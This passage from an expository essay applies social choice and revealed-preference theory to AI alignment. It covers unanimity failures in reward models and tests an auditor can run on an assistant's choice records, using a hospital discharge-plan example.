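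The rule can take a lot of computation, because for each place in the ranking it may have to test every remaining option by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Ranking 100 options can mean solving about 5,000 of these programs. The rule also needs data on which pairs are unanimous, whereas RLHF usually collects only a few comparisons from each person. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from samples. Finally, the rule isn't *separable*, meaning that it can produce the same ranking for each of two groups but a different one when they are combined. A linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, is separable but breaks unanimity.

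Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary fitting method but change the data. In each comparison, the difference between the two options' features has a direction and a length. They prove that a linear fit respects unanimity if these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths. On such data, for weights of a given size, a person's loss depends only on how closely the direction of the weights matches that of her own. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, turning them towards everyone's weights at once would reduce every person's loss, so they couldn't have been the best fit.

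Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Majority consistency can still fail on this ideal data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this failure matters much, because with two opposed groups, majority consistency would force the reward to switch completely from favouring one group to favouring the other as the split passed 50%.

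Another option is to give up the single reward, for example by keeping one reward function per person and drawing one at random. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that following a randomly chosen person satisfies unanimity and gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. But their definition of unanimity is weaker because it applies only when everyone has the same preferences. A method could satisfy it and still rank c above c′ in the counterexample, where the two groups agree on only one pair.

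### Evidence from real preferences

Ge and colleagues say that their results are theoretical, but Nasipuri and colleagues have since measured the failure on real preferences. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help people with opposing views find common ground. For each of the 2,710 questions in the data, five people ranked four statements. They sampled 500 questions at a time, represented each statement as an embedding of 768 numbers, and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry reward model.

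On average, the fitted reward reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.71% of the other pairs with a majority. Five hundred questions with four statements each give at most 3,000 pairs, and the reported rates imply that about a quarter were unanimous. The reward therefore probably reversed fewer than twenty unanimous pairs per sample. This rate is low, but unanimous pairs are the easiest to get right, and the researchers counted errors on the same pairs they had used for fitting.

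They also tested an alternative that allows a small correction to each option's linear reward. A linear program finds corrections that satisfy both axioms on the options in the data. The corrections can't carry over to new responses, so the researchers also penalise the linear part for every pair it gets wrong on its own. Without the corrections, the linear part reversed 0.44% of unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the other majority pairs. The computation took about 12 minutes, compared with 50 for the Bradley-Terry fit.

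These studies prove that the failure can occur in simplified versions of reward models, but none of them tests a deployed one. The Habermas experiment fitted a new reward on a general-purpose embedding, whereas developers often train the whole network. Testing a deployed model would require its scores and a set of pairs that several people had each judged.

Larger groups also agree unanimously less often, so there are fewer unanimous pairs to check. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider unanimity more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. In that case, a reward model would violate unanimity if it gave a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

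## Splitting a unanimity rule into separate rankings

An auditor who has only the choice record must infer rankings that could have produced the assistant's choices. She learns most from a full-set record, which lists every acceptable plan on each menu. Suppose the supplier claims that the assistant accepts a plan unless all stakeholders prefer the same other plan on the menu. The auditor can then try to recover the unanimity relation from the record and split it into complete rankings, one for each supposed stakeholder.

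Groups of people seldom leave such records because they usually settle on one option. An auditor can ask an AI assistant for the whole list, but the list may not match what the assistant would recommend on the ward.

### Why a split always exists

Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller proved in 1941 that every partial ranking is the unanimity relation of some list of complete rankings. So once the auditor finds a partial ranking that explains the record, she knows that some group of people could have produced it.

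For each pair of options x and y that the partial ranking leaves uncompared, the proof builds two complete rankings. The first lists x and everything above x, then everything else, ordering each group consistently with the partial ranking. Nothing in the later group can be above anything in the earlier one, because by transitivity it would also be above x and so belong in the earlier group. The complete ranking therefore agrees with the partial ranking wherever the partial ranking compares two options. It also puts x above y, because y is not above x and so falls in the later group. Swapping x and y in the construction gives the second ranking, which puts y above x.

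If we do this for every uncompared pair, all the rankings agree on the pairs that the partial ranking compares, and for every other pair, at least two of them disagree. So their unanimity relation is exactly the partial ranking we started with.

The hospital's three uncompared pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C) allow up to six rankings, all with D last. We need only two, since A > B > C > D and C > B > A > D disagree on all three pairs.

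### Three conditions on the record

The auditor starts with a list of menus and needs to know which records come from a partial ranking. *Choice functions over a finite set* (Moulin, 1985) gives three conditions for identifying them. F(S) is the set of plans that the assistant accepts from menu S, and we assume that the assistant always accepts at least one. A ∩ B is the set of plans in both A and B, A ∪ B is the set of plans in at least one of them, and A ⊆ B means that A is contained in B.

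| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff | If the assistant accepts a plan from a menu, it accepts it from every smaller menu that contains the plan | If T ⊆ S, then F(S) ∩ T ⊆ F(T) |
| Expansion | If the assistant accepts a plan from each of two menus, it accepts it from the two combined | F(S) ∩ F(T) ⊆ F(S ∪ T) |
| Aizerman | Removing rejected plans from a menu never makes another rejected plan acceptable | If F(S) ⊆ T ⊆ S, then F(T) ⊆ F(S) |

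Chernoff's condition is property α, which also appears in the test for a single ranking. A record that covers all menus fits the unanimity rule for some list of complete rankings if and only if it satisfies all three conditions. Moulin says none of his main results is original. Aizerman and Malishevski published a general theory in 1981, and the results had existed in Russian for some time before *Choice functions over a finite set* made them readily available in the West.

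Each record below violates the condition at the top of its column and satisfies the other two. The entries are the plans the assistant accepts.

| Menu | Breaks Chernoff | Breaks expansion | Breaks Aizerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A, B | A |
| B, C | B, C | B, C | B |
| A, C | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C | A |

In the record that breaks Chernoff's condition, the assistant rejects B when A is the only alternative. Under the unanimity rule, this means everyone prefers A to B. Adding C doesn't change how anyone ranks A and B, so the assistant should still reject B, but it accepts B.

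In the record that violates expansion, the assistant accepts B when offered B with A and when offered B with C, so neither A nor C is better than B for everyone. But it rejects B when offered all three, even though none of them is better than B for everyone.

In the record that breaks Aizerman's condition, the choices from pairs imply that everyone prefers A to B and B to C. Everyone must then prefer A to C, but the assistant accepts both when offered only those two. The choice from all three plans shows the same fault, because the assistant accepts only A there but also accepts C once B, another rejected plan, is removed.

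We rank x above y when the assistant accepts only x from the pair. The three conditions are enough because the assistant's choices from pairs determine its choices from every larger menu. Chernoff's condition implies that if the assistant accepts a plan from a large menu, it also accepts that plan when paired with each rival separately. Expansion implies the converse, that if the assistant accepts a plan in each of these pairs, it also accepts the plan from the large menu.

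The last step is to show that the relation is transitive. If A is above B and B is above C, the assistant must reject both B and C from the menu of all three, which leaves only A. By Aizerman's condition, removing B cannot make C acceptable, so A is above C. The relation is therefore transitive, and Dushnik and Miller's theorem supplies the rankings. Without Aizerman's condition, as Benavoli and Azzimonti note, the record still comes from a relation with no cycles, but that relation may not be transitive. If it isn't, it cannot be the unanimity relation of any list of complete rankings.

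With three plans, there are 189 possible full-set records over all menus. Only 19 satisfy all three conditions, one for each of the six complete and thirteen partial rankings. With four plans, only 219 of about 26 million records do, so an assistant that accepted plans at random would almost certainly violate at least one condition.

### A rule that accepts only favourites

An assistant could instead accept every plan that at least one stakeholder ranks first among those on the menu. We can call this the union-of-tops rule and write it as F(S) = top₁(S) ∪ … ∪ top_K(S), where topₖ(S) is stakeholder k's favourite plan on menu S. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe such choices as pseudo-rational.

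Suppose one person ranks three plans A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The unanimity rule accepts all three, because each person prefers B to the other person's favourite. The union-of-tops rule accepts only A and C, because nobody ranks B first. The difference matters if B is a compromise that both people could accept.

The two rules agree on pairs, so the union-of-tops rule produces exactly the record in the table that breaks expansion. No list of rankings, however long, could produce that record under the unanimity rule. A record fits the union-of-tops rule for some list of rankings if and only if it satisfies Chernoff's and Aizerman's conditions. *A Consequence of Chernoff and Outcasting* (Lahiri, 1999) gives a simpler proof, by induction, that these conditions are sufficient. Lahiri credits the theorem to Aizerman and Malishevski. "Outcasting" is another name for Aizerman's condition.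 Of the 189 records for three plans, 22 satisfy both conditions: the 19 that fit the unanimity rule and three more, in each of which a different plan is the compromise that gets dropped.

Together, Chernoff's and Aizerman's conditions mean that removing rejected plans from a menu doesn't change what the assistant accepts. *Theory Choice_Functions*, a collection of computer-checked proofs, sets out how the two combine. An auditor who can run the assistant can therefore easily spot-check both rules by deleting some of the plans it rejected and asking again.

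Any record that fits the unanimity rule also fits the union-of-tops rule, though it may require different rankings. In the hospital, the patient's, clinician's and manager's rankings give identical full-set records under both rules on all eleven menus, so the auditor can't tell from the record which rule the assistant follows.

The number of stakeholders an auditor infers depends on which rule she assumes. Under the union-of-tops rule, each person contributes one plan per menu, so an assistant that accepts A, B and C from the full menu must be serving at least three people. Under the unanimity rule, an assistant that makes the same choices could be serving only two.

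### Running the test

For the unanimity rule, the auditor can turn the theory into a procedure:

1. Look at every pair. If the assistant accepts only one of the two plans, put that plan above the other. If it accepts both, leave them uncompared.
2. Check that the resulting relation is transitive.
3. For each larger menu, work out which plans have nothing above them, and check that the assistant accepts exactly those.
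4. Build complete rankings from the uncompared pairs.

If an assistant's choices fail the second or third step, no list of rankings could produce them. An audit against known rankings can rule out only those rankings. If an assistant accepts both plans from each pair among A, B and C, but accepts only A and C when offered all three, its supplier can't blame the failure on the auditor having consulted the wrong people.

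The hospital record under the unanimity rule passes. Its six pairs put A, B and C above D and leave A, B and C uncompared with one another. This relation is transitive because no plan is both above one plan and below another. From each of the five larger menus, the assistant accepts every available plan except D. The auditor can then explain the record with two rankings, A, B, C, D and C, B, A, D.

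With more options, most of the work is in the third step. Twenty options give 190 pairs but 1,048,555 menus of two or more. At one menu per second, an assistant would need about twelve days to answer them all. The auditor can instead ask about every pair, which fully determines the relation, and then test a random sample of larger menus. If the assistant departs from the relation on 1% of the larger menus, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one departure.

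### Different people, the same record

The auditor's list of two rankings differs from the list of the patient's, the clinician's and the manager's rankings, but both lists have the same unanimity relation. The two lists therefore give the same full-set record on every menu, so asking the assistant for more choices among these four plans wouldn't help the auditor tell them apart.

Many other lists of rankings would also explain the record. A list does so as long as every ranking in it puts D last and, for each pair among A, B and C, at least one person ranks each option above the other. There are six complete rankings with D last, and 39 sets of these rankings meet both conditions: 3 sets of two rankings, 14 of three, and 22 of four or more. Several people can also share a ranking, so the number of stakeholders has no upper limit.

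If the auditor took the two-person explanation literally, she would draw false conclusions about the ward. She would think B was nobody's favourite, although the clinician ranks it first. She would also expect a vote between A and B to end in a tie, although two of the three real stakeholders prefer A. The only preference the record establishes is the unanimous one for every other plan over D.

The rankings may all belong to one person. In *A Theory of Choice Under Internal Conflict*, Teschl and Arlegi model a person with two motivations that can conflict, and show that such a conflict could explain some choices that look inconsistent by the usual standard of rationality. An assistant that accepts A, B and C might be serving one patient who is torn between privacy and speed.

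Inferring that people are cooperating is equally hard. Sprumont's *On the testable implications of collective choice theories* (2000) considers two people who each pick an action. An observer sees which pairs of actions they choose as the available actions change. One might expect a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither person can gain by changing only her own action, if both act only for themselves, and a Pareto optimal pair if they cooperate. Sprumont proves that whenever some preferences explain the choices as Nash equilibria, some preferences also explain them as Pareto optimal. If one AI agent negotiated for the patient and another for the ward, an auditor who didn't know their preferences couldn't prove that they were cooperating by showing that some preferences would make their joint choices Pareto optimal.

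### How many rankings a record requires

An auditor can use a record to find the minimum number of stakeholders, but not the actual number. Dushnik and Miller defined the *dimension* of a partial ranking as the smallest number of complete rankings whose unanimity relation equals it. The hospital's relation has dimension two. It leaves at least one pair uncompared, so one complete ranking can't produce it, and the auditor has already found two that together do.

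Two rankings are always enough when there are five options or fewer. The hospital has four plans, so under the unanimity rule, no full-set record over them could prove that the assistant serves three parties rather than two.

With six options, two rankings may not be enough to reproduce a unanimity rule. Suppose plans A, B and C also come in budget versions, a, b and c. Everyone prefers each full plan to the budget versions of the other two, so A is above b and c, B is above a and c, and C is above a and b. No other preference is unanimous. In particular, people disagree about whether A is better than a, perhaps because some of them don't want the extra visits.

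Since A and a are uncompared, somebody must rank a above A. That person must also rank B and C above a, and A above b and c, because everyone does. Her ranking therefore runs: B and C in some order, then a, then A, then b and c in some order. She ranks B above b and C above c, so she can't be the person who prefers b to B or the person who prefers c to C. By the same reasoning, neither of those preferences can belong to the same person as the other. The record needs at least three people, and three are enough:

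| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a to A | B | C | a | A | b | c |
| Prefers b to B | A | C | b | B | a | c |
| Prefers c to C | A | B | c | C | a | b |

The auditor could use this record to disprove a supplier's claim that the assistant balanced the interests of exactly two parties under the unanimity rule. She could never disprove a claim that it served more than three, because the extra parties might hold rankings already on the list. Demuynck uses the same six-option pattern to show that two people's rankings can't always account for a group's choices when the auditor already knows some of their shared preferences.

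The pattern extends to any number of plans. Ten plans with ten budget versions, arranged in the same way, need ten rankings. This is the maximum for 20 options, because with four or more options the dimension is at most half the number of options.

### Finding the fewest rankings

If every pair is in the record, the auditor can quickly find some list of rankings that explains it. The method from Dushnik and Miller's theorem uses at most two rankings per uncompared pair, which could mean 380 rankings for 20 options. A list that long isn't much use when ten or fewer rankings would do, but finding a shorter one can be hard. Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that deciding whether a partial ranking has dimension K or less is NP-complete for every fixed K of three or more. Several fast methods exist for two rankings.

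Demuynck extends these results to choice records. He asks whether a given number of rankings can explain a full-set record under the unanimity rule, and the answer depends on whether the record includes every pair:

| Number of rankings | Every pair in the record | Some pairs may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| One | Fast | Fast |
| Two | Fast | NP-complete |
| Three or more | NP-complete | NP-complete |

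For three or more rankings, he turns a partial ranking into a record of pairs. If the ranking compares the two options in a pair, the assistant accepts the higher one; otherwise it accepts both. K rankings explain this record exactly when the partial ranking has dimension K or less. A fast way to check whether K rankings explain a record would therefore also be a fast way to check whether a partial ranking has dimension K or less, and none is known.

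For two rankings with every pair observed, Demuynck's test follows the procedure above and also checks that the relation has dimension two or less. The problem becomes hard when pairs are missing, because choices from a larger menu may not show which option dominates which. Suppose the assistant accepts A, B and C from the hospital's full menu and rejects D, and the record contains no pairs that include D. At least one of the three plans is better than D for everybody, but the auditor doesn't know which. With many menus like this, she has to work out which plan dominates the rejected one in each, and the answer for one menu can rule out answers for others.

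Demuynck shows that records of this kind can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables, which can each be true or false, and clauses, which each contain three claims such as "v₁ is true" or "v₂ is false". Solving it means assigning values to the variables so that every clause contains at least one correct claim. In Demuynck's construction, each variable becomes four options that the two rankings can arrange in only two ways, one for true and one for false. Each clause becomes a menu of four options from which the assistant rejects one. Any option that dominates the rejected one corresponds to a correct claim, so two rankings explain the whole record exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

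These are worst-case results, but they give an auditor who can run the assistant herself a good reason to ask about every pair. For 20 options, 190 extra questions are enough to move the two-person problem from the table's hard column to its easy one. An auditor who has only the supplier's log can't ask about the missing pairs.

### Tests for two people

Economists have studied the two-person case closely because many households have two decision-makers. Echenique and Ivanov (2011), in *Implications of Pareto efficiency for two-agent (household) choice*, ask when an observer who sees only a household's choices can explain them as Pareto optimal. They reduce the question to a graph-colouring problem, in which linked points in a network must have different colours.

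The six-option example can be treated as a graph-colouring problem. With two people, every disputed pair has one person on each side, so exactly one of them prefers a to A, and likewise b to B and c to C. Each of these three preferences is a point in the graph, and each person is a colour. Two points are linked if no single person could hold both preferences, so linked points need different colours. Someone who preferred both a to A and b to B would have a circular ranking, because everyone also prefers A to b and B to a. The same goes for the other combinations, so all three points are linked to one another, and two colours aren't enough.

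When only two colours are available, colouring is quick. The auditor colours one point, gives its neighbours the other colour, and carries on until she has coloured everything or found two linked points that need the same colour. If the network has separate parts, she repeats this for each one.

Echenique and Ivanov also prove that explaining the choices is equivalent to solving a system of quadratic equations. The example again gives an idea of why. Let p, q and r stand for the three preferences, each equal to 1 if the first person holds it and −1 if the second does. Linked preferences must belong to different people, so pq = −1, qr = −1 and pr = −1. Multiplying the three equations gives p²q²r² = −1, which is impossible because a square is never negative.

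An auditor can learn more by assuming something about the shape of people's preferences. Suppose the options are discharge after one, two, three, four or five days. Rankings are *single-peaked* along this order if each person has a favourite day and likes the other days less the further they are from it in either direction. If one person's favourite is day two and the other's is day four, the unanimity rule accepts days two, three and four from the full menu. It rejects day one because both people prefer day two, and day five because both prefer day four.

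Arlegi and Teschl (2022), in *Pareto rationalizability by two single-peaked preferences*, work out which records of choices fit two single-peaked rankings when the order of the options along the line is fixed in advance. The record must satisfy Moulin's conditions and one more, which is that there is a central range of options and the choices exclude options far from it.

With this assumption, a record that passes provides more information. The options at the two ends of the range accepted from the full menu must be the two people's favourites, although the record doesn't show whose is whose. This conclusion may be wrong if the assumption is wrong. The hospital's record fits two single-peaked rankings along the line A, B, C, D, which would make A and C the only favourites and leave out the clinician's favourite. But no line makes all three real stakeholders' rankings single-peaked, because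 a single-peaked ranking never puts the middle one of three options last, and each of A, B and C comes last among the three for somebody on the ward.

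## Why single recommendations rarely refute unanimity

An assistant that recommends one plan from each menu doesn't list the other plans it would have accepted, so the auditor can't use the methods for splitting a full-set record. A supplier who says the assistant respects unanimity claims only that each recommendation is in the menu's Pareto set for some group of stakeholders. Demuynck proves that no record can refute this claim if the auditor knows nothing about the stakeholders.

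### Two people who agree on nothing

In the proof, the first stakeholder has any ranking of the options and the second has the reverse, so they never prefer the same option in a pair. Their unanimity relation is therefore empty and no option dominates another, so the Pareto set of every menu is the whole menu, which includes whatever the assistant chose. If the supplier claims more than two stakeholders, the others can have either ranking.

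In the hospital's circular record, the assistant chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single ranking fits these choices, but one person's ranking of A, B, C, D and another's of D, C, B, A together account for them. The first person agrees with the choices of A over B and B over C, and the second agrees with the choice of C over A. The same two rankings would also account for a record in which the assistant made the opposite choice each time, recommended D to every patient, or tossed a coin. With these rankings, all 20,736 ways of choosing one plan from each of the eleven menus pass, compared with 576 when the auditor uses the real rankings.

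So "consistent with some stakeholders' unanimity" is an empty finding when the rankings are free, because it is true of every assistant.

Learning some of the rankings doesn't help if one person's ranking could still be anything. If the patient and the clinician fill in their forms but the manager doesn't, the manager might hold the reverse of the patient's ranking, and again no plan is dominated. To refute a recommendation directly, the auditor needs to know that every stakeholder prefers the same other plan on the menu. She might learn this from choices that each person made alone. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) examines a similar problem by identifying which ways of dividing goods could be Pareto efficient given each person's past consumption.

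### Judgements that everyone shares

Demuynck makes the claim refutable by adding a list of comparisons on which the auditor knows that all stakeholders agree. He calls this list a dominance relation and gives three examples of where one might come from:

- One bundle of public goods has at least as much of every good as another, and more of some.
- One set of desirable outcomes contains everything in another set and something extra.
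- One income distribution leaves no more people below any given income than another does, and fewer below some.

On the ward, one plan might include everything in another plan plus a service that all three people want.

A short list of shared preferences can be enough for an audit. If the auditor knows only that everyone prefers A, B and C to D, she can reject every record she could reject using the three full rankings, because the three people agree on nothing else. If she knows only that everyone prefers A to D, 3,456 of the 20,736 possible records pass.

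These are direct contradictions, in which the assistant chose an option while a better one was on the same menu. Demuynck calls this restriction trivial, and it has no force if no menu contains two options that the list compares. His six-option example shows that choices can also contradict the list indirectly. It uses the pattern of three full plans A, B and C with budget versions a, b and c, where everyone prefers each full plan to the budget versions of the other two. This time the auditor knows those preferences in advance, and her record contains only three recommendations:

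| Menu | Recommendation | Ranking that somebody must hold |
|---|---|---|
| A, a | a | a above A, and A above b and c |
| B, b | b | b above B, and B above a and c |
| C, c | c | c above C, and C above a and b |

Each recommendation passes by itself, since the auditor doesn't know how anyone compares A with a. Together, though, they mean that each budget plan must be somebody's favourite of the three. Two people can have only two favourites between them, so two stakeholders can't explain the record. Three can, with the same rankings that explained the full-set version of the pattern. (Demuynck's paper calls the options a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂, d₁ and d₂, and prints the third menu as {c₁, c₂} where it should read {d₁, d₂}.)

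The test is still weak. There are eight ways to choose from these three menus, and the other seven are all consistent with two stakeholders. Indirect contradictions also disappear if the supplier can claim any number of stakeholders. By Dushnik and Miller's theorem, some group of people agrees on exactly the comparisons in the list and those that follow by transitivity, and for that group only direct contradictions count. If the supplier claims three stakeholders, an indirect contradiction needs a list of dimension four or more, which requires at least eight options, so with four discharge plans the auditor needs to check only for direct contradictions.

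With more options, the complete test can be hard. Demuynck proves that it is NP-complete for any fixed number of stakeholders, two or more. For three or more, he again starts from the problem of finding a partial ranking's dimension. He uses the partial ranking as the known judgements. For each pair x and y it leaves uncompared, the assistant in the record chooses y from those two, but x when the menu includes an extra option. So at least one stakeholder must prefer y to x, and at least one must prefer x to y. The stakeholders have to agree on every pair the partial ranking compares and disagree on every other pair, so K of them can explain the record exactly when the dimension is K or less.

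For two stakeholders, he uses a puzzle whose variables appear in groups of three. The solver must make each variable true or false so that no group is all true or all false. Each variable represents a pair of options that the two people rank in opposite orders, and its value records who prefers which option. The known judgements link the pairs so that if all three values in a group were equal, one person's ranking would be circular.

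### Nobody worse off than before

Even without a list of shared judgements, the auditor often knows the default, which is what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. For example, a patient might have stayed on their current plan. Bossert and Sprumont (2002), in *Efficient and Non-Deteriorating Choice*, study groups that choose an option that is not dominated and that nobody likes less than the default. They assume that nobody is indifferent between any two options, because people who were indifferent between all of them would be consistent with any record of choices.

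The second requirement means that the record itself supplies unanimous judgements. If the assistant moves a patient from A to C, everyone must prefer C to A. Consider the circular record again, this time as a series of changes to one patient's plan:

| Menu | Default | Choice | What everyone must prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | A | C | C to A |
| B, C | C | B | B to C |
| A, B | B | A | A to B |

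No one's ranking can contain all three preferences, so the record fails however many stakeholders there are. This result depends on the defaults, though. If the assistant had made the same three choices by leaving patients on their existing plans, the record would provide no evidence of anyone's preferences and would pass.

The two requirements together are stricter than either one alone. Suppose the assistant can choose any plan, and it moves one patient from B to A and another from C to B. Everyone could welcome both changes if they all ranked the plans A, B, C, D. But the first change shows that everyone prefers A to B, so the assistant should not have chosen B for the second patient while A was available. Bossert and Sprumont turn this reasoning into a general check:

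1. For each change, put the chosen option above the default.
2. Extend these comparisons by transitivity.
3. Fail the record if the assistant ever chose an option while another option above it was on the menu.

This resembles Richter's test for a single ranking, except that choosing an option ranks it above only the default, not everything else on the menu. Any record that meets the two requirements passes the check. For n stakeholders, where n is at least two, any record that passes also meets the requirements if there are fewer than 2(n + 1) options. The auditor can therefore rely on the check for three stakeholders and up to seven options, which includes the hospital's case. For two stakeholders the limit is five options. The six-option record that passes without meeting the requirements is another version of the full and budget plans.

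If every option is available every time and only the default varies, the check works for any number of options. It also becomes simpler, because the assistant only has to avoid ever choosing an option it has moved somebody off, whatever the default. To see why this is enough, suppose everyone ranks the options that the assistant has chosen at least once above all the others. Suppose also that one person ranks the chosen options in any order and everyone else ranks them in the reverse order. Every change then moves people from an option that was never chosen to one that they all rank higher, and no option dominates any of the chosen ones.

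An assistant that always keeps the default passes every version of this audit, because the requirement rules out changes that hurt people but doesn't oblige the assistant to make changes that would help them.

### Tenants who swap homes

Economists have run tests of this kind on real data, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, Salman, Lombardi and colleagues (2025) consider tenants who receive homes from a public authority and then exchange them. The observer sees who had each home before and after the exchange, but doesn't know anyone's preferences. Each tenant could have kept her first home, so the observer can assume that anyone who moved prefers her new one. Even so, any set of moves could be efficient, because every tenant might like her final home best.

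To make the claim refutable, Salman and colleagues group tenants into types by characteristics such as income and assume that everyone of the same type has the same preferences. If two tenants of the same type swap homes, one move implies that their type prefers the second home and the other implies that it prefers the first, so the swap can't have benefited both. If they belong to different types, there is no contradiction. In general, the final allocation could be efficient and leave nobody worse off exactly when a graph of the revealed preferences contains no cycle, which a computer can check quickly.

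Salman and colleagues applied their tests to social housing lettings in England from 2021–22, covering 18 local authorities and 2,266 people. The tests accepted some markets and rejected others, and the verdicts changed with how the researchers built and grouped the data. Splitting a type into smaller ones can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, so a supplier could pass the test by claiming that every stakeholder is unique. The researchers therefore recommend publishing each verdict with the grouping used to reach it. They had to reconstruct the moves from two snapshots, and they don't treat the results as a judgement on English housing.

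Their work also suggests that NP-completeness may matter less in practice than in theory. They tested whether any group of tenants could have traded their original homes among themselves and all done better. This problem is NP-complete, but the comparisons already fixed by the data settled 4,591 of the 4,622 rejections without a search.

### Couples who share a budget

Household spending is easier to test because the options have prices and quantities. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior*, assume that more of a good never makes anyone in the household worse off, whoever consumes it, and that the household spends its budget efficiently. Its members may have different preferences, and their bargaining power may change from one purchase to the next.

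These assumptions rule out some behaviour. Suppose, for example, that a couple buys food, fuel and clothing for three months. Each month, a different good costs £10 a unit and the other two cost £1. The couple always buys five units of the expensive good and one of each of the others, for £52. At that month's prices, the baskets from the other two months would cost £16 each, so the couple could buy both and have £20 left.

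If each partner liked some other month at least as much as this one, an efficient couple would have bought the other two months' baskets instead, which would leave neither partner worse off, and used the spare £20 to make at least one better off. So each month must be at least one partner's favourite of the three. This is impossible with three months and only two partners, so no preferences can explain the couple's spending. The argument is the same as for the three budget plans, but here the auditor gets the known judgements from the prices and the assumption that more is better.

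In *Collective Household Consumption Behavior*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2010) test models of household consumption on survey data from Russia. A model that treats a couple as one decision-maker did not fit the data very well. The general model of two decision-makers did fit, but the researchers warn that it may be too permissive to reject. They therefore tried stricter versions that specify which goods the partners share and which they consume privately, and most couples' choices still fit. Information about who consumed what made the tests considerably more powerful. An auditor on the ward could similarly ask which parts of a discharge plan affect only the patient and which also affect the staff.

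### One consistent member of an inconsistent group

Even when a group's record fails, some of its members may have chosen sensibly. In *Revealed Preferences of Individual Players in Sequential Games*, Nishimura (2021) asks how an observer could identify those members when people act one after another. He calls the first mover rational, even if the others aren't, if she correctly predicts how they will respond to each of her possible actions and then picks the action that leads to the outcome she likes best.

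In one example, a seller decides whether to enter a market, and a buyer then chooses a product. The buyer prefers a competitor's product to the seller's unless a third product, a decoy, is also available. No ranking explains the buyer's choices, because removing the decoy, which he never picks, changes what he buys. The seller enters when the decoy is available and stays out when it isn't. Her choices are rational because she correctly predicts when the buyer will pick her product, and she profits only if he does.

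Nishimura proves that the record is consistent with a rational first mover exactly when it meets three conditions:

- An outcome is chosen from many possible first actions exactly when it is also chosen in a comparison with each alternative action separately.
- When there are two possible actions, she avoids an outcome of one exactly when she prefers every outcome that would follow the other.
- The preferences that she reveals in simple choices between two outcomes are consistent with one another and with her other choices.

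The same test works for anyone who acts later, if the observer treats that person's decision as the start of a new game. Suppose the hospital assistant draws up a shortlist and the clinician picks a plan from it. With a rich enough record, the auditor could test each separately and might find that the assistant follows a stable ranking while the clinician's choices depend on decoys.

To test whether the assistant and the clinician chose rationally, the auditor needs to see the shortlists as well as the final plans. Nishimura cites earlier proofs that rational players could have produced any record of outcomes if the observer doesn't know what options each player had. So a log of only the final plans could never show that the assistant or the clinician had chosen irrationally.

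## Attributing each choice to one stakeholder

Besides claiming that each recommendation is undominated, a supplier might claim that each is some stakeholder's favourite among the plans on that menu, and that this person's ranking determined the choice. This stronger claim rules out a compromise that nobody ranks first, even if no other plan dominates it.

If the auditor has the three forms from the ward, she can sometimes tell whose ranking a recommendation matches. On the full menu, a recommendation of A matches only the patient's ranking, B only the clinician's and C only the manager's. When the menu has only A and B, B still matches only the clinician's ranking, but A matches both the patient's and the manager's. D matches nobody's ranking when another plan is available.

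Without the forms, she has to look for rankings that would explain the choices. Kalai and colleagues call a list of complete rankings a *rationalization by multiple rationales* if, for every menu, at least one ranking on the list puts the chosen option above everything else available. In symbols, if c(S) is the choice from menu S, then c(S) = topₖ(S) for some k. The definition doesn't limit how the ranking that applies can change from menu to menu. Many lists explain any given record, so Kalai and colleagues look for the shortest, and the explanation is less meaningful the longer that list has to be.

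It takes two rankings to explain the hospital's circular record, in which the assistant chose A over B, B over C and C over A. The rankings of any two of the three people on the ward are enough, because each person's ranking conflicts with only one choice, and that choice is different for each person. So the auditor can't use this record to show that the assistant served all three people, or to work out which two it served.

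### How many rankings are enough

For N options, a list of N rankings with a different option at the top of each explains every possible record. Whatever the assistant chose, somebody on the list wanted it most. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough:

1. Pick an option b that the assistant doesn't choose from the full menu.
2. For each of the other options, write a ranking with that option first and b second.
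3. If the assistant chose something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice.
4. If it chose b, the menu wasn't the full one, so some option x was missing. In the ranking that starts x, b, the highest available option is b.

Three rankings can therefore explain any record of choices among the hospital's four plans. A supplier can't fail the test if it claims that each choice was the favourite of one of three unnamed parties.

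Some records of choices rule out the claim that every choice follows one of two stakeholders' rankings. Suppose the assistant recommends A from the full menu, C from A, B and C, D from A, C and D, and B from A, B and D. A stakeholder whose ranking explains the first choice must rank A highest, so her ranking can't explain the other three, which were all made when A was available. A second stakeholder's ranking would have to explain all three by placing C above B, D above C and B above D, which no ranking can do. Of the 20,736 possible records over all eleven menus, 3,072 need three rankings. The other 17,664, or 85%, need only one or two, so even the two-party claim is hard to refute with so few plans.

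Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of records that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain tends to zero. Their proof assumes that the record covers every menu. With 20 options, 19 rankings can explain any record, but by their formula 18 rankings can explain less than 0.2% of records, even if we pick the rankings after seeing the choices.

The proof first shows that we can give each ranking on the list a different top option. If there are at most N − 2 rankings, at least two options, a and b, are never on top. One of them, say a, is above the other in at most half of the rankings. The assistant can't choose a from any menu that contains a, b and the top options of the rankings that put a above b, because every ranking puts either b or its own top option above a. With 20 options, there are at least 512 such menus, and a randomly chosen record could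 fit the rankings only if a wasn't chosen from any of them.

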